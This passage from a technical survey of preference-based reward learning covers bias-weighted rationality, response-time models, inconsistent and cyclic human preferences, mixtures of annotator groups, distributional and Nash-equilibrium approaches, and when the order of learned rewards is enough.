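Horter and colleagues let β vary between answers, depending on whether a cognitive bias seems to have influenced the answer. In one of their examples, the Linda problem, people read about a woman who cares about social justice, and most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

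In their method, a language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the person's choice. The β for that answer is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k determines how sharply β falls around it. With k = 30 and θ = 0.4, the settings for their larger dataset, β is 0.998 at D = 0.2, 0.5 at D = 0.4 and 0.002 at D = 0.6. The reward model trains on the usual logistic loss, with each answer's own β.

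They used two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases: BRU, with 205 questions, and CogBias, with about 30,000. For each question, they kept one correct or least biased answer and one biased answer. They simulated the labels instead of collecting them from people, with three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer. They trained a reward model on the labels, used it to train a language model, and measured how often the language model chose correctly on new questions.

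| | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42% | 41% |
| After training with a fixed β | 2% | 9–10% |
| After training with an adjusted β | 68% | 49% |

The adjusted β did far better than any fixed value on both datasets. On BRU, which had only 21 test questions, the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant. On CogBias, the method still reached 54 percent when biased labels outnumbered correct ones by five to one.

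#### Why a lower β cannot reverse an error

Lowering β moves the probability of each answer towards 1/2. This can reduce the effect of a systematic error, but it can never make a vote for the worse answer count as evidence for the better one.

The method works here because some of the simulated labels were correct. For a question with one correct label and three biased ones, the best-fitting reward favours the correct answer only if the correct label's β is more than three times that of each biased label. If the judge gives the correct choice D = 0.35 and the biased choice D = 0.45, the β values are 0.82 and 0.18, so the reward favours the correct answer. A fixed β cannot meet this condition, which is why every fixed value failed. A β that depended only on the question also failed, with 9.4 percent on BRU, because it treats all four labels alike.

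If all four labels had favoured the biased answer, no positive β would have helped. Lowering β for every label on a question can make the result worse, because the same choices then imply a larger reward gap in favour of the biased answer.

To reverse an error, the response model has to predict that people will often choose the worse answer. For example, it could subtract a constant for the pull of the bias:

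P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap − bias)))

If the bias is known to be 2 and people choose correctly 25 percent of the time, the gap is 0.9 in favour of the correct answer. But from the answers to this question we can estimate only the difference between the gap and the bias, so we need another source for the size of the bias.

In Horter and colleagues' experiments, the outside information came from the judge, which identified the more biased answer in 98 percent of BRU pairs and 82 percent of held-out CogBias pairs, after the researchers had used 20 labelled examples of each CogBias bias to correct the judge's systematic mistakes. Both figures are higher than the final model's accuracy. The researchers compared the method with fixed and random values of β, but not with training on the judge's choices alone, so it is unclear how much the simulated human labels contributed. The method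 improved almost nothing where the judge was close to guessing.

These questions also have correct answers, unlike many preference questions. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide which human judgements to discount risks paternalism.

### Response time as a second observation

A person's choice shows which option they prefer, and the time they take can show how strongly. Psychologists usually describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it clearly favours one option. The evidence starts at 0 and changes at an average rate μ, called the drift. The person picks A when the evidence reaches a barrier at +a, and B when it reaches −a.

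For reward learning, μ is the reward difference r(A) − r(B), and a is the person's caution. The probability of picking A is

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aμ))

This is the logistic rule with β = 2a, so a more cautious person has a higher β.

The mean decision time follows from the evidence at the moment of choice. It is +a when the person picks A and −a when they pick B, so its average is a × (P(A) − P(B)), which equals a × tanh(aμ). (The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from zero.) The average evidence must also equal the drift multiplied by the mean time. Therefore

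mean time = (a/μ) × tanh(aμ)

or a² when μ = 0.

Choices depend only on the product of caution a and preference strength μ, so a strong preference with little caution can produce the same choices as a weak preference with a lot of caution. The decision times will differ, however. Dividing P(A) − P(B) by the mean decision time gives μ/a, which together with the product aμ determines both a and μ.

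For example, two people each pick A 88.1 percent of the time, so 2aμ = 2 and aμ = 1 for both. The first takes 0.76 seconds on average and the second takes 3.05. Dividing P(A) − P(B), which is 0.762 for both, by the average time gives a μ/a of 1 for the first person and 0.25 for the second.

| | Picks A | Mean time | aμ | μ/a | Strength μ | Caution a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 88.1% | 0.76 s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
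| Second person | 88.1% | 3.05 s | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |

If one person's preference were twice as strong as another's, but the other person were twice as cautious, a system that saw only their choices could not tell them apart.

Times are most useful when preferences are strong, because choices then hardly vary. The next table shows this for a = 1.

| Drift μ | Picks the better option | Mean time |
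|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 s |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 s |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 s |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 s |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 s |

If a is known to be 1, telling a drift of 3 from a drift of 4 with reasonable confidence takes about 2,000 choices, but only about 20 response times.

### Learning rewards from choices and times

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used the ratio μ/a to learn rewards that are weighted sums of known features. For each question, their method divides a person's average choice by their average response time, then fits the weights to these ratios by linear regression. They simulated a system that had to find the best of several options using a limited amount of a person's time. On three real datasets, using response times as well as choices led to significantly fewer wrong recommendations than using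 choices alone.

This method needs several answers to each question, which large preference datasets rarely contain. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, developed a method for questions that people answer only once. It first makes a rough estimate r₀ of the reward gap from choices alone, and an estimate t of the mean time for each question. With a = 1, it then looks for the reward gap r that minimises the average of

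(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

where T is the recorded time and Y is 1 if the person picked A and −1 if they picked B.

The middle term makes the result less sensitive to errors in the first step. Without it, overestimating the mean time by 10 percent would make the estimated reward gap about 9 percent too small. The result is correct when the term is included and either r₀ or t is correct, and if both are off by 10 percent, the error is about 1 percent.

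Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the error of the choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the reward, while the error of their method grows only polynomially. Their method also did better in experiments, including one with a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. But they simulated all the choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model, using an existing reward model as the true reward. The experiments therefore show that the method works if people follow that model, but they don't test whether people do.

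Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, avoid estimating the mean time separately by minimising the average of T × g²/2 − Y × g, where Y is the choice and T is the response time. This average is smallest when g equals the average choice divided by the average time. They tested the method on data from an experiment in which people chose between a smaller amount of money now and a larger amount later. After training on 100 choices from each person, the model predicted 40 further choices with an average error rate of 6 percent, and did better than a model trained on choices alone. The experiment used real response times, but its options were much simpler than two pages of text.

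### The average preference of a mixed group

When people's preferences differ, their choices can misrepresent the group's average preference. Suppose 70 percent of people slightly prefer B (drift μ = −0.5) and 30 percent strongly prefer A (μ = 2), all with a = 1. The average drift is 0.25 in favour of A, but people choose A in only 48 percent of the comparisons.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times make it possible to recover the average, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. The method converts each answer into an estimate of that person's drift, positive for A and negative for B, with a size that depends on the response time. Each estimate is very noisy, but the estimates are correct on average for every drift, so their mean approaches the group's average drift. At a = 1,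 the sizes are as follows.

| Response time | Size of the drift estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 4.0 |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 |
| 1 s | 0.16 |
| 2 s | 0.004 |

The method assumes that everyone is equally cautious, and it estimates that level of caution from the fastest answers. In simulations, its error kept falling as the data grew, while the error of the choice-only method stopped falling.

The researchers also tested the new method on 13,793 choices by 98 people from the same money experiment. They fitted each person's preferences separately, averaged them, and checked how closely each method recovered the direction of this average from pooled, anonymous answers. With 5,000 answers, the new method was off by about 4 degrees and the choice-only method by about 6.5. The improvement is modest, and the problem had only two features. The test is also imperfect because the individual fits used only choices,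 so they could not separate how strong people's preferences were from how cautious they were.

### Problems with real response times

A recorded response time includes reading as well as deciding. In the table above, an answer decided in 0.2 seconds would be recorded at 0.7 seconds if it also took half a second to read the question. Failing to account for that reading time would reduce the drift estimate from 4.0 to 0.47. Echenique and colleagues' 2026 paper corrects for reading time when that time is the same for every answer, but leaves varying reading times for future work.

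Reading times vary widely when people compare texts. Echenique and colleagues suggest accounting for this by adding a reading-difficulty feature to the drift. But the drift has a direction, so the feature would make one answer more likely, whereas long texts should slow down both choices.

Distraction has a similar effect, because a strong preference looks weak if someone checks their phone before answering. Careless fast answers may distort the estimates more, since an accidental click after 0.1 seconds gives a drift estimate of 9. Capping the estimates would limit this distortion but add some bias.

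People also differ in caution, so the 2026 method's estimate of caution approaches that of the least cautious person in the group, which distorts all the drift estimates. Developers can reduce the problem by estimating caution separately for known groups, such as people who used the same interface. A person's caution may also depend on the question. Someone who thinks longer about medical advice because it matters more will seem to have weaker preferences about it.

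Comparing preference strength between people also requires assuming that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. Doubling a person's drift, barriers and noise together would leave their choices and response times unchanged. The model therefore measures preferences relative to each person's noise, so an average across people gives less weight to those with noisier evidence.

The simple drift-diffusion model also implies that, for a given drift, wrong answers take as long as right ones. But Echenique and colleagues (2025) note that errors are often faster than correct answers in difficult tasks. An extended model with a random starting point can account for this, and they show how to adapt their method to it.

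*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. It uses only the order of response times, and only among answers from the same annotator or a similarly uniform group. The method sorts a person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and treats this as a ranking of the reward gaps from largest to smallest, with a gap of zero added in last place. It then uses the Plackett–Luce model to calculate the ranking's probability. If the faster of two answers has a fitted gap of 1.7 and the slower one 0.5, the probability is 0.42. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 0.17, so training favours larger gaps for faster answers.

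With simulated response times, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model using 61 to 83 percent as much data, even though the simulated annotators worked at different speeds. The researchers then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset of language-model answers with real response times from 227 crowdworkers. Response times did poorly there, even after the comparisons were grouped by annotator and text length. The researchers suggest that the annotation process may explain this, since the crowdworkers also had to rate the strength of their preferences and justify them, which added to the recorded times.

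The same method did work with a different measure of strength, the agreement among the four people who judged each pair. It raised the score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 3 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, and matched Bradley–Terry's score with about 30 percent fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires several people to judge every pair, whereas recording response times takes almost no extra effort.

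## Whether one stable reward lies behind the answers

The objections so far concern what people judge and how reliably they judge it. They still assume that one stable reward function lies behind all the answers. Three different claims count against that assumption:

- People give different answers when they face the same question twice. Every noisy-choice model predicts this.
- People's answers form cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Noise produces some cycles in single answers, but if one reward function lies behind the answers, the choice probabilities of the usual models never form a cycle.
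- Different people have different reward functions. Noise cannot cause lasting differences between people, but the two look alike in a dataset with one answer per person.

### Asking the same question twice

If a person picks the better option with probability p, and their errors on two occasions are independent, they give the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| Reward gap (β = 1) | Picks the better option | Same answer twice |
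|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% |

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of people's preferences. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, where one answer drew on stored personal information and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 pairs, or 68.0 percent. They did so in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called an answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better".

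A noisy-choice model can explain these figures. If all the pairs were equally hard, people who pick the better answer 80 percent of the time would produce 68 percent agreement. The model also predicts more changes among slight preferences, because those pairs tend to be closely matched, but the sample is too small to confirm it. The two rates differ by 15 points, with a standard error of about 11 even if all the answers were independent, and 17 out of 29 is compatible with tossing a coin. Some of the 24 changed answers may also have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals.

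The researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, because people's slight preferences were so inconsistent. A reward model can predict more than 68 percent of answers even when a person's two answers agree only 68 percent of the time. Both answers contain errors, so a model with the true reward would match a single answer 80 percent of the time.

A changing reward could produce the same rate of agreement as random errors. Suppose someone never makes mistakes, but wants short answers on 80 percent of days and long ones on the rest. If they choose between the same short and long answer on two days, and their moods on those days are independent, they will make the same choice 68 percent of the time. To tell this person from a noisy one, researchers would have to look at many pairs together, because independent errors change each choice separately, while a change of mood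 reverses all the choices between short and long answers at once. Retests after different delays would also help, since agreement should keep falling as the delay grows if the reward drifts.

People can be much more consistent when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the texts in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. People may have less stable views about which text they prefer than about how similar two texts are.

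### Whether strong preferences are more reproducible

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether strong preferences are easier to reproduce across people. They used HelpSteer3, in which several annotators judge each pair of answers. They held out one annotator's judgement, kept the case only if at least two others remained and all of them preferred the same answer, and then checked whether the held-out annotator agreed. This gave 7,165 held-out judgements on 2,467 pairs.

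| Average strength of the others' preference | Held-out judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 ("slightly better" is 1) | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 ("much better" is 3) | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 points higher for the strongest preferences than for the weakest, with a 95 percent interval of 3.0 to 4.3 points. This again fits the noisy-choice model, since people should disagree more when the options are close in reward. But the audit cannot show why strong preferences are more reproducible, and Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that the reason could be larger reward gaps or less noise.

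The agreement rates are a poor measure of how often people disagree, because the audit left out every case in which the other annotators were divided. Nobody dissented in 3,929 judgements, which is also surprising because people in the retest contradicted or withdrew a quarter of their own "much better" answers. Outliers may already have been removed from the dataset. The labels in its predecessor, HelpSteer2, came from the three most similar answers to each pair. If HelpSteer3 kept only judgements within two points of each other, for example, a dissenting vote could remain only where the others had answered "slightly better", which would produce the pattern in the table.

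Without such selection, people agree much less. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well language models follow instructions, a pool of 16 annotators who had passed a qualification test gave four judgements per item. On average, an annotator's judgement matched the others' 67.0 percent of the time, close to the 68 percent of the time that people agreed with themselves in the retest. If both figures came from the same people and pairs, noise alone could explain nearly all the disagreement, even if everyone had the same reward. But the figures come from different tasks, so the comparison still has to be made with the same people and pairs.

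### Answers that may not express a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some feedback does not reflect a preference. They draw on survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which many people's answers to political questions were only weakly related to their answers at another time. Converse concluded that many of them had no opinion and answered anyway. They also cite experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in which people chose one option over another but put a higher number on the one they had rejected. No single reward function can match both the choice and the number.

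The researchers looked for similar problems in two datasets. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers from 0 to 100, they found 683 cases in which one person rated two very similar prompts and answers. In 20 percent of these cases, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They also report that the typical annotator was inconsistent in 56 percent of cases, which fits the overall 20 percent only if the annotators with the most cases were much more consistent than the rest.

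They then examined 44 cases in which a person had given identical answers ratings at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 cases showed no real preference and that 14 showed preferences constructed on the spot. Because they selected only cases with inconsistent ratings, these counts do not measure how often people are inconsistent.

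In PluriHarms, annotators rate how harmful a prompt is. Ghafouri and colleagues' figure of 36 percent inconsistency across 673 cases overstates the problem, because 392 of the cases involve prompts that ought to receive different ratings. The other 281 cases are better evidence, since they come from three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. The two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of these cases and by more than 30 points in 17 percent. One annotator rated two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

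Defenders of the standard approach could handle some of these cases with a richer noise model. If someone has no preference about a greeting, β should be close to zero for that question, so the answer will have almost no effect on the learned reward. If someone prefers A to B in 75 percent of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this can count as a weak preference. But as with cognitive biases, a lower β cannot correct for a wording that pushes most people in the same direction. Developers would have to ask the same question in different words to measure that effect.

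Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise. The more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. Carelessness could explain part of this. If most prompts are harmful, random ratings will tend to be too low. Someone who would rate every prompt at 80, but answers at random a fifth of the time, averages 74. The inconsistent annotators may also have been more permissive, in which case excluding them would remove a point of view along with the noise. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve reward models.

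Consistency checks miss disagreement between annotators who have stable but different rewards. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may repeat their own answers when asked the same questions again.

### Testing for cycles

Noise alone produces some cycles. Someone who answers the three comparisons among three items at random produces a cycle 25 percent of the time. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using such triples to measure an annotator's consistency, and points out that cycles can also arise when an annotator changes criterion between questions. An annotator might prefer sentence 1 to sentence 2 and sentence 2 to sentence 3 for grammar, but sentence 3 to sentence 1 for fluency. This person's preferences may still be transitive on each criterion.

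A sound test requires asking one person about each pair many times to estimate the probabilities that they pick A over B, B over C and C over A. All three probabilities can exceed 50 percent if the person switches between several rewards, but not if their answers follow a single Bradley–Terry reward. Any ranking of A, B and C satisfies at most two of the three preferences, so if the person has some transitive ranking on each occasion, the probabilities add up to at most 2. Only a sum above 2 shows that the person's preferences are sometimes cyclic.

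In the classic experiment, from 1969, Amos Tversky used gambles in which a slightly higher prize came with a slightly lower chance of winning. After a preliminary session with 18 students, he selected eight who seemed prone to cycles and asked them about each pair 20 times. Most of them tended to choose the higher prize when two gambles were similar and the better chance when they were far apart, which produced cycles in their choice probabilities. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober re-examined these data and more than 20 other studies. They concluded that many of the results were consistent with people having transitive preferences at every moment but changing them over time.

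So the evidence for cyclic preferences within one person is weak, and weaker than the evidence against a single fixed reward. These experiments used simple gambles, and researchers cannot repeat the test with the usual language-model datasets. According to Khorasani and colleagues, only one of the 22,756 prompts in their HelpSteer3 training data has comparisons that link three or more answers in a loop.

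A group's majority preferences can also form a cycle even when every member is consistent. If a third of people rank A, B, C, a third rank B, C, A, and a third rank C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward function can match the majority's preference on every pair if and only if there is no such cycle.

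### What happens when people are pooled

Pooling people's answers can mislead even without cycles. Suppose 60 percent of people favour A by 4 and 40 percent favour B by 8, all with β = 1. A wins 98.2 percent of comparisons in the larger group and 0.03 percent in the smaller one, so it wins 0.6 × 0.982 + 0.4 × 0.0003, or 59 percent, overall. A single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to these pooled comparisons gives a gap of 0.36 in favour of A. But the average gap across people is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.8, which favours B.

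More data will not correct this, because both groups already answer almost without error. The comparisons therefore show how many people prefer each option, but hardly anything about how strongly they prefer it. If the smaller group favoured B by 80 instead of 8, A's share would fall by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

Oddly, more noise would make the estimate more accurate. With β = 0.1, people who feel more strongly are noticeably more consistent, and A wins only 48.3 percent of comparisons. The fitted gap is −0.67, close to the true average.

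Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. This includes who the annotator is, which instructions they received, and any information they have that the system lacks. In one example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from mostly wealthy students. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This makes the answers slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the grant.

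### The link to Borda counts

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to answers with hidden context ranks the options by their Borda counts. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another option, which is equivalent to its score in the Borda voting rule. The proof assumes that every pair is equally common in the data and that the reward model can give each option any value.

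At the best fit, each option's total predicted wins must equal its total actual wins. Options with higher rewards have more predicted wins, so the rewards must put the options in order of their actual wins. With a penalty on large rewards, the predicted and actual totals differ, but the order is the same.

For example, suppose that 60 percent of people rank A, B, C, that 40 percent rank B, C, A, and that nobody makes mistakes.

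| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to C. The model predicts that 58 percent of people will choose B over A, but only 40 percent do. Borda counts can also fail to choose an option that wins every head-to-head contest, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among their known defects.

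The result also depends on which options the developer includes. Without C, A's reward would be 0.41 higher than B's. Annotators may also have a reason to lie. If the 60 percent falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the average for B would fall to 40 percent, and A would get the highest reward.

Borda counts do not always mislead. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order matches the order of average rewards if hidden context adds independent variation of the same kind to every option. Ordinary errors of judgement might meet this condition. The grant example does not, because some students care far more about the grant than others do. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the order of average rewards from unlimited comparisons alone. (Response times can supply the missing information, but only under stronger assumptions.)

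### Why pairs hide the groups

An even split can hide strong disagreement, as the earlier example of opposed rankings showed. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, without information about who gave each answer, a broad class of estimation methods cannot reliably estimate how much a reward gap varies between people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that if annotators have to choose, some apparent disagreement may come from ties they could not report.

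Rankings can reveal the groups even when people make errors. Suppose half the people have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half have 0, 1 and 2, so that each option in any pair is chosen half the time overall. The next table shows how often each ranking occurs if people follow the Plackett–Luce model.

| Ranking | Two opposed groups | Everyone answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 25.5% | 16.7% |
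| C, B, A | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Each of the other four | 12.2% | 16.7% |

The rankings A, B, C and C, B, A appear more often than chance would produce, which shows that people are not answering at random. Developers could get similar information by asking each annotator several pairwise questions and recording who gave which answers.

Raheja and Pochhi credit the general result about pairs to Qin and colleagues, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* credit Chidambaram and colleagues. Rankings of three items are not always enough either. Zhao and Xia (2019) prove in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that some different mixtures of two groups produce the same rankings of three items. Rankings of four items rule this out. A guarantee for three items therefore needs further assumptions, such as rewards that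 depend on features many items share.

### Learning several rewards

If people belong to groups, a developer can learn a reward function for each group along with the group's share of the population. The probability of a ranking is then

P(ranking) = share₁ × P(ranking | r₁) + share₂ × P(ranking | r₂) + …

where each term follows the Plackett–Luce model. In the 60/40 example, such a model could recover a group that favours A by 4 and another that favours B by 8, instead of a gap of 0.36 that describes nobody. A chatbot could then ask users what they want, or its developers could decide openly how to balance the groups. *MoPLEx* (2026) develops a way to estimate these mixtures in order to train language models towards several objectives.

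Mixtures need richer data than a single reward does. Zhao and Xia's result requires full rankings of at least 2k items to rule out every ambiguous case for k groups. Allowing rare exceptions can reduce the length needed. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021), which applies mixtures to robots, proves that rankings of six items are then enough for two groups and rankings of eight for six groups. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) warns that when the data do not determine the mixture, the fitted groups can be very different from the real ones.

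The developer also must choose the number of groups and how to combine their rewards. The model determines each group's reward only relative to that group's noise, so an average of −0.8 in the example is meaningful only if both groups are equally noisy. A mixture also assumes that each person stays in one group, at least while completing a ranking.

### Learning a distribution for each option

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which needs only ordinary comparisons and gives each option a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version, each option has its own mean and standard deviation, and choices follow Thurstone's general formula without the term for correlation between impressions. A second version gives each option a probability for each of several fixed reward values, so the distribution can have more than one peak.

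They tested both versions on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful chatbot response and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input did not include which instructions applied to each pair. They measured the share of the variation in reward that came from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. The method therefore detected that the combined data mixed two standards.

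They also used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, and checked how often each model gave the harmful response a higher reward than a safe one. The cautious versions in the table score each response by the first percentile of its reward distribution.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
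| Ordinary | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed reward values | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Distributional models did worse than the ordinary model on jailbreaks until the researchers added cautious scoring, so the benefit came from avoiding responses with uncertain rewards. This caution suits harmful content, but in other settings it would let a small group block a response it strongly dislikes.

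The method does not keep track of which rewards belong to the same person. Suppose 60 percent of people value A at 4 and B at 0, the other 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 8, and nobody makes mistakes. A wins 60 percent of comparisons. But if we give the model the correct distribution for each option and draw the two rewards independently, A wins only 48 percent, counting ties as half. Training will therefore move the model away from the correct distributions to match people's choices. A wide distribution is a useful warning, but it does not show whether people disagree, make mistakes or follow different instructions.

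### Preferences without a reward

A more radical approach is to stop assigning a reward to each option. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains a model that takes two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first to the second. This model can represent cycles, and with enough data it predicts the choice rates in a mixed population. In the example with A, B and C, it would correctly predict that 60 percent of people prefer A to B. Adding or removing comparisons with C would not change this prediction, even though doing so reversed the order of the rewards.

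Munos and colleagues define the best policy without a reward, using a game in which two policies each propose a response and a randomly chosen person picks between them. They take the best policy to be a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists, even when preferences are cyclic, because a policy can choose among responses at random.

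They illustrate this with three types of people whose pooled preferences form a cycle. If the types are almost equally common, say 30.3, 34.8 and 34.8 percent, a reward model gives one response a slightly higher reward than the others, and the best policy for that reward always produces that response. A tiny change in the population can give a different response the highest reward. The Nash equilibrium instead produces the three responses 34.8, 34.8 and 30.3 percent of the time, and these shares change smoothly with the population.

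Munos and colleagues say that this fits the diversity of human preferences better. It does when preferences form cycles, but if one response wins every head-to-head contest, the equilibrium always produces that response. In the 60/40 example, the policy would always choose A, however strongly the minority preferred B. The approach avoids the distortions of Borda counts by following majorities, but it does not measure how much people care.

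The two approaches can disagree even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Munos and colleagues consider three responses with rewards of 0, 2.2 and 0.69, and a policy that must use the first response twice as often as the second. Using only these two gives an average reward of 0.73, more than the 0.69 from always using the third. But people would prefer the third response to this mixture 50.5 percent of the time, because the mixture's high average comes from a response that appears only a third of the time.

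To find the equilibrium, their algorithm repeatedly improves the policy against a blend of itself and the starting model. They prove that it converges in a simplified setting that penalizes drift from the starting model. In an experiment on summaries, the best version beat a policy trained with an ordinary reward model 59.8 percent of the time. A language model, PaLM 2, judged the summaries, so the result does not show which ones people would prefer. The researchers say that a fair comparison was difficult and that they did not intend to show that their method was superior.

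*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested whether a general preference model can learn cyclic preferences. It created the cycles by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next, for example by comparing A with B on honesty and B with C on helpfulness. The test therefore shows that the model can represent cycles, but not that human preferences contain them.

Giving up rewards also has practical drawbacks. If a single reward would have been adequate, learning preferences between pairs of responses is harder than learning one number for each response. A preference model can predict which of two responses is better, but not whether both are bad. Developers also can't combine its output with other objectives, such as a robot's energy use, until they decide how much weight to give a particular chance of being preferred.

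## What a wrong response model does to the learned reward

No response model describes people exactly, so developers need to know which errors will spoil the learned reward. That depends largely on how they use the reward. A chatbot that drafts several answers and sends the one with the highest reward needs only the order of the rewards. A robot that weighs a faster route against a greater chance of spilling coffee also needs the sizes of the rewards.

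### When the order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the Bradley–Terry model is sound but not necessary for choosing among a language model's answers, because any increasing function of the true reward would lead to the same choice. They call a learned reward order-consistent if it ranks pairs of answers as the true reward does.

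Order consistency is a much weaker assumption than the logistic rule. It only requires that people pick the better answer more than half the time, and more often as the reward gap grows. The ranking that agrees with people's choices as often as possible then favours the better answer in every pair, whatever the exact error rate, because people choose the better answer more often than the worse one.

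Some human errors don't meet this condition. The benchmark B-Pref includes simulated teachers who make mistakes, skip questions or are short-sighted. To compare such errors, suppose clip A has rewards of 3 and then 0, and clip B has rewards of 0 and then 2, so A is better by 1. The table shows what the logistic rule would infer from four imaginary teachers with β = 1.

| Teacher | Picks A | Fitted gap |
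|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational | 73% | 1.0 |
| Also flips 10 percent of answers | 68% | 0.8 |
| Also skips half the questions at random | 73% | 1.0 |
| Also gives the first reward half weight | 38% | −0.5 |

Flipped answers shrink the gap between the learned rewards, and skipped questions only slow learning. But the teacher who neglects the start of a clip reverses the order of the rewards, and more answers from this teacher would increase the system's confidence in the wrong ranking.

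The argument also depends on having answers about every pair whose order matters. Language-model datasets typically compare each answer with only one other, so the system has to infer most of the order indirectly, and the sizes of the gaps matter again. Suppose A is better than C by 4, B is better than D by 1.9, and D is better than C by 1.9, so that A is better than B by 0.2. If people compare only these three pairs and flip 10 percent of their answers, the plain logistic rule puts A above C by 2.0 but B above C by 2.7, so it ranks B above A. This happens because flipping shrinks large estimated gaps proportionally more than small ones, so the two smaller gaps add up to more than the large one. A neural network can reduce such errors by learning from similar answers in other comparisons, but this does not guarantee the right order.

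Sun and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it is weak when labels are noisy. If a model agrees with 95 percent of people's choices, their bound guarantees, at best, that it orders at least 11 percent of pairs correctly. At 99 percent agreement, that minimum rises to at most 60 percent. The simpler argument about majorities is more convincing when its conditions hold.

#### Rewards from an ordinary classifier

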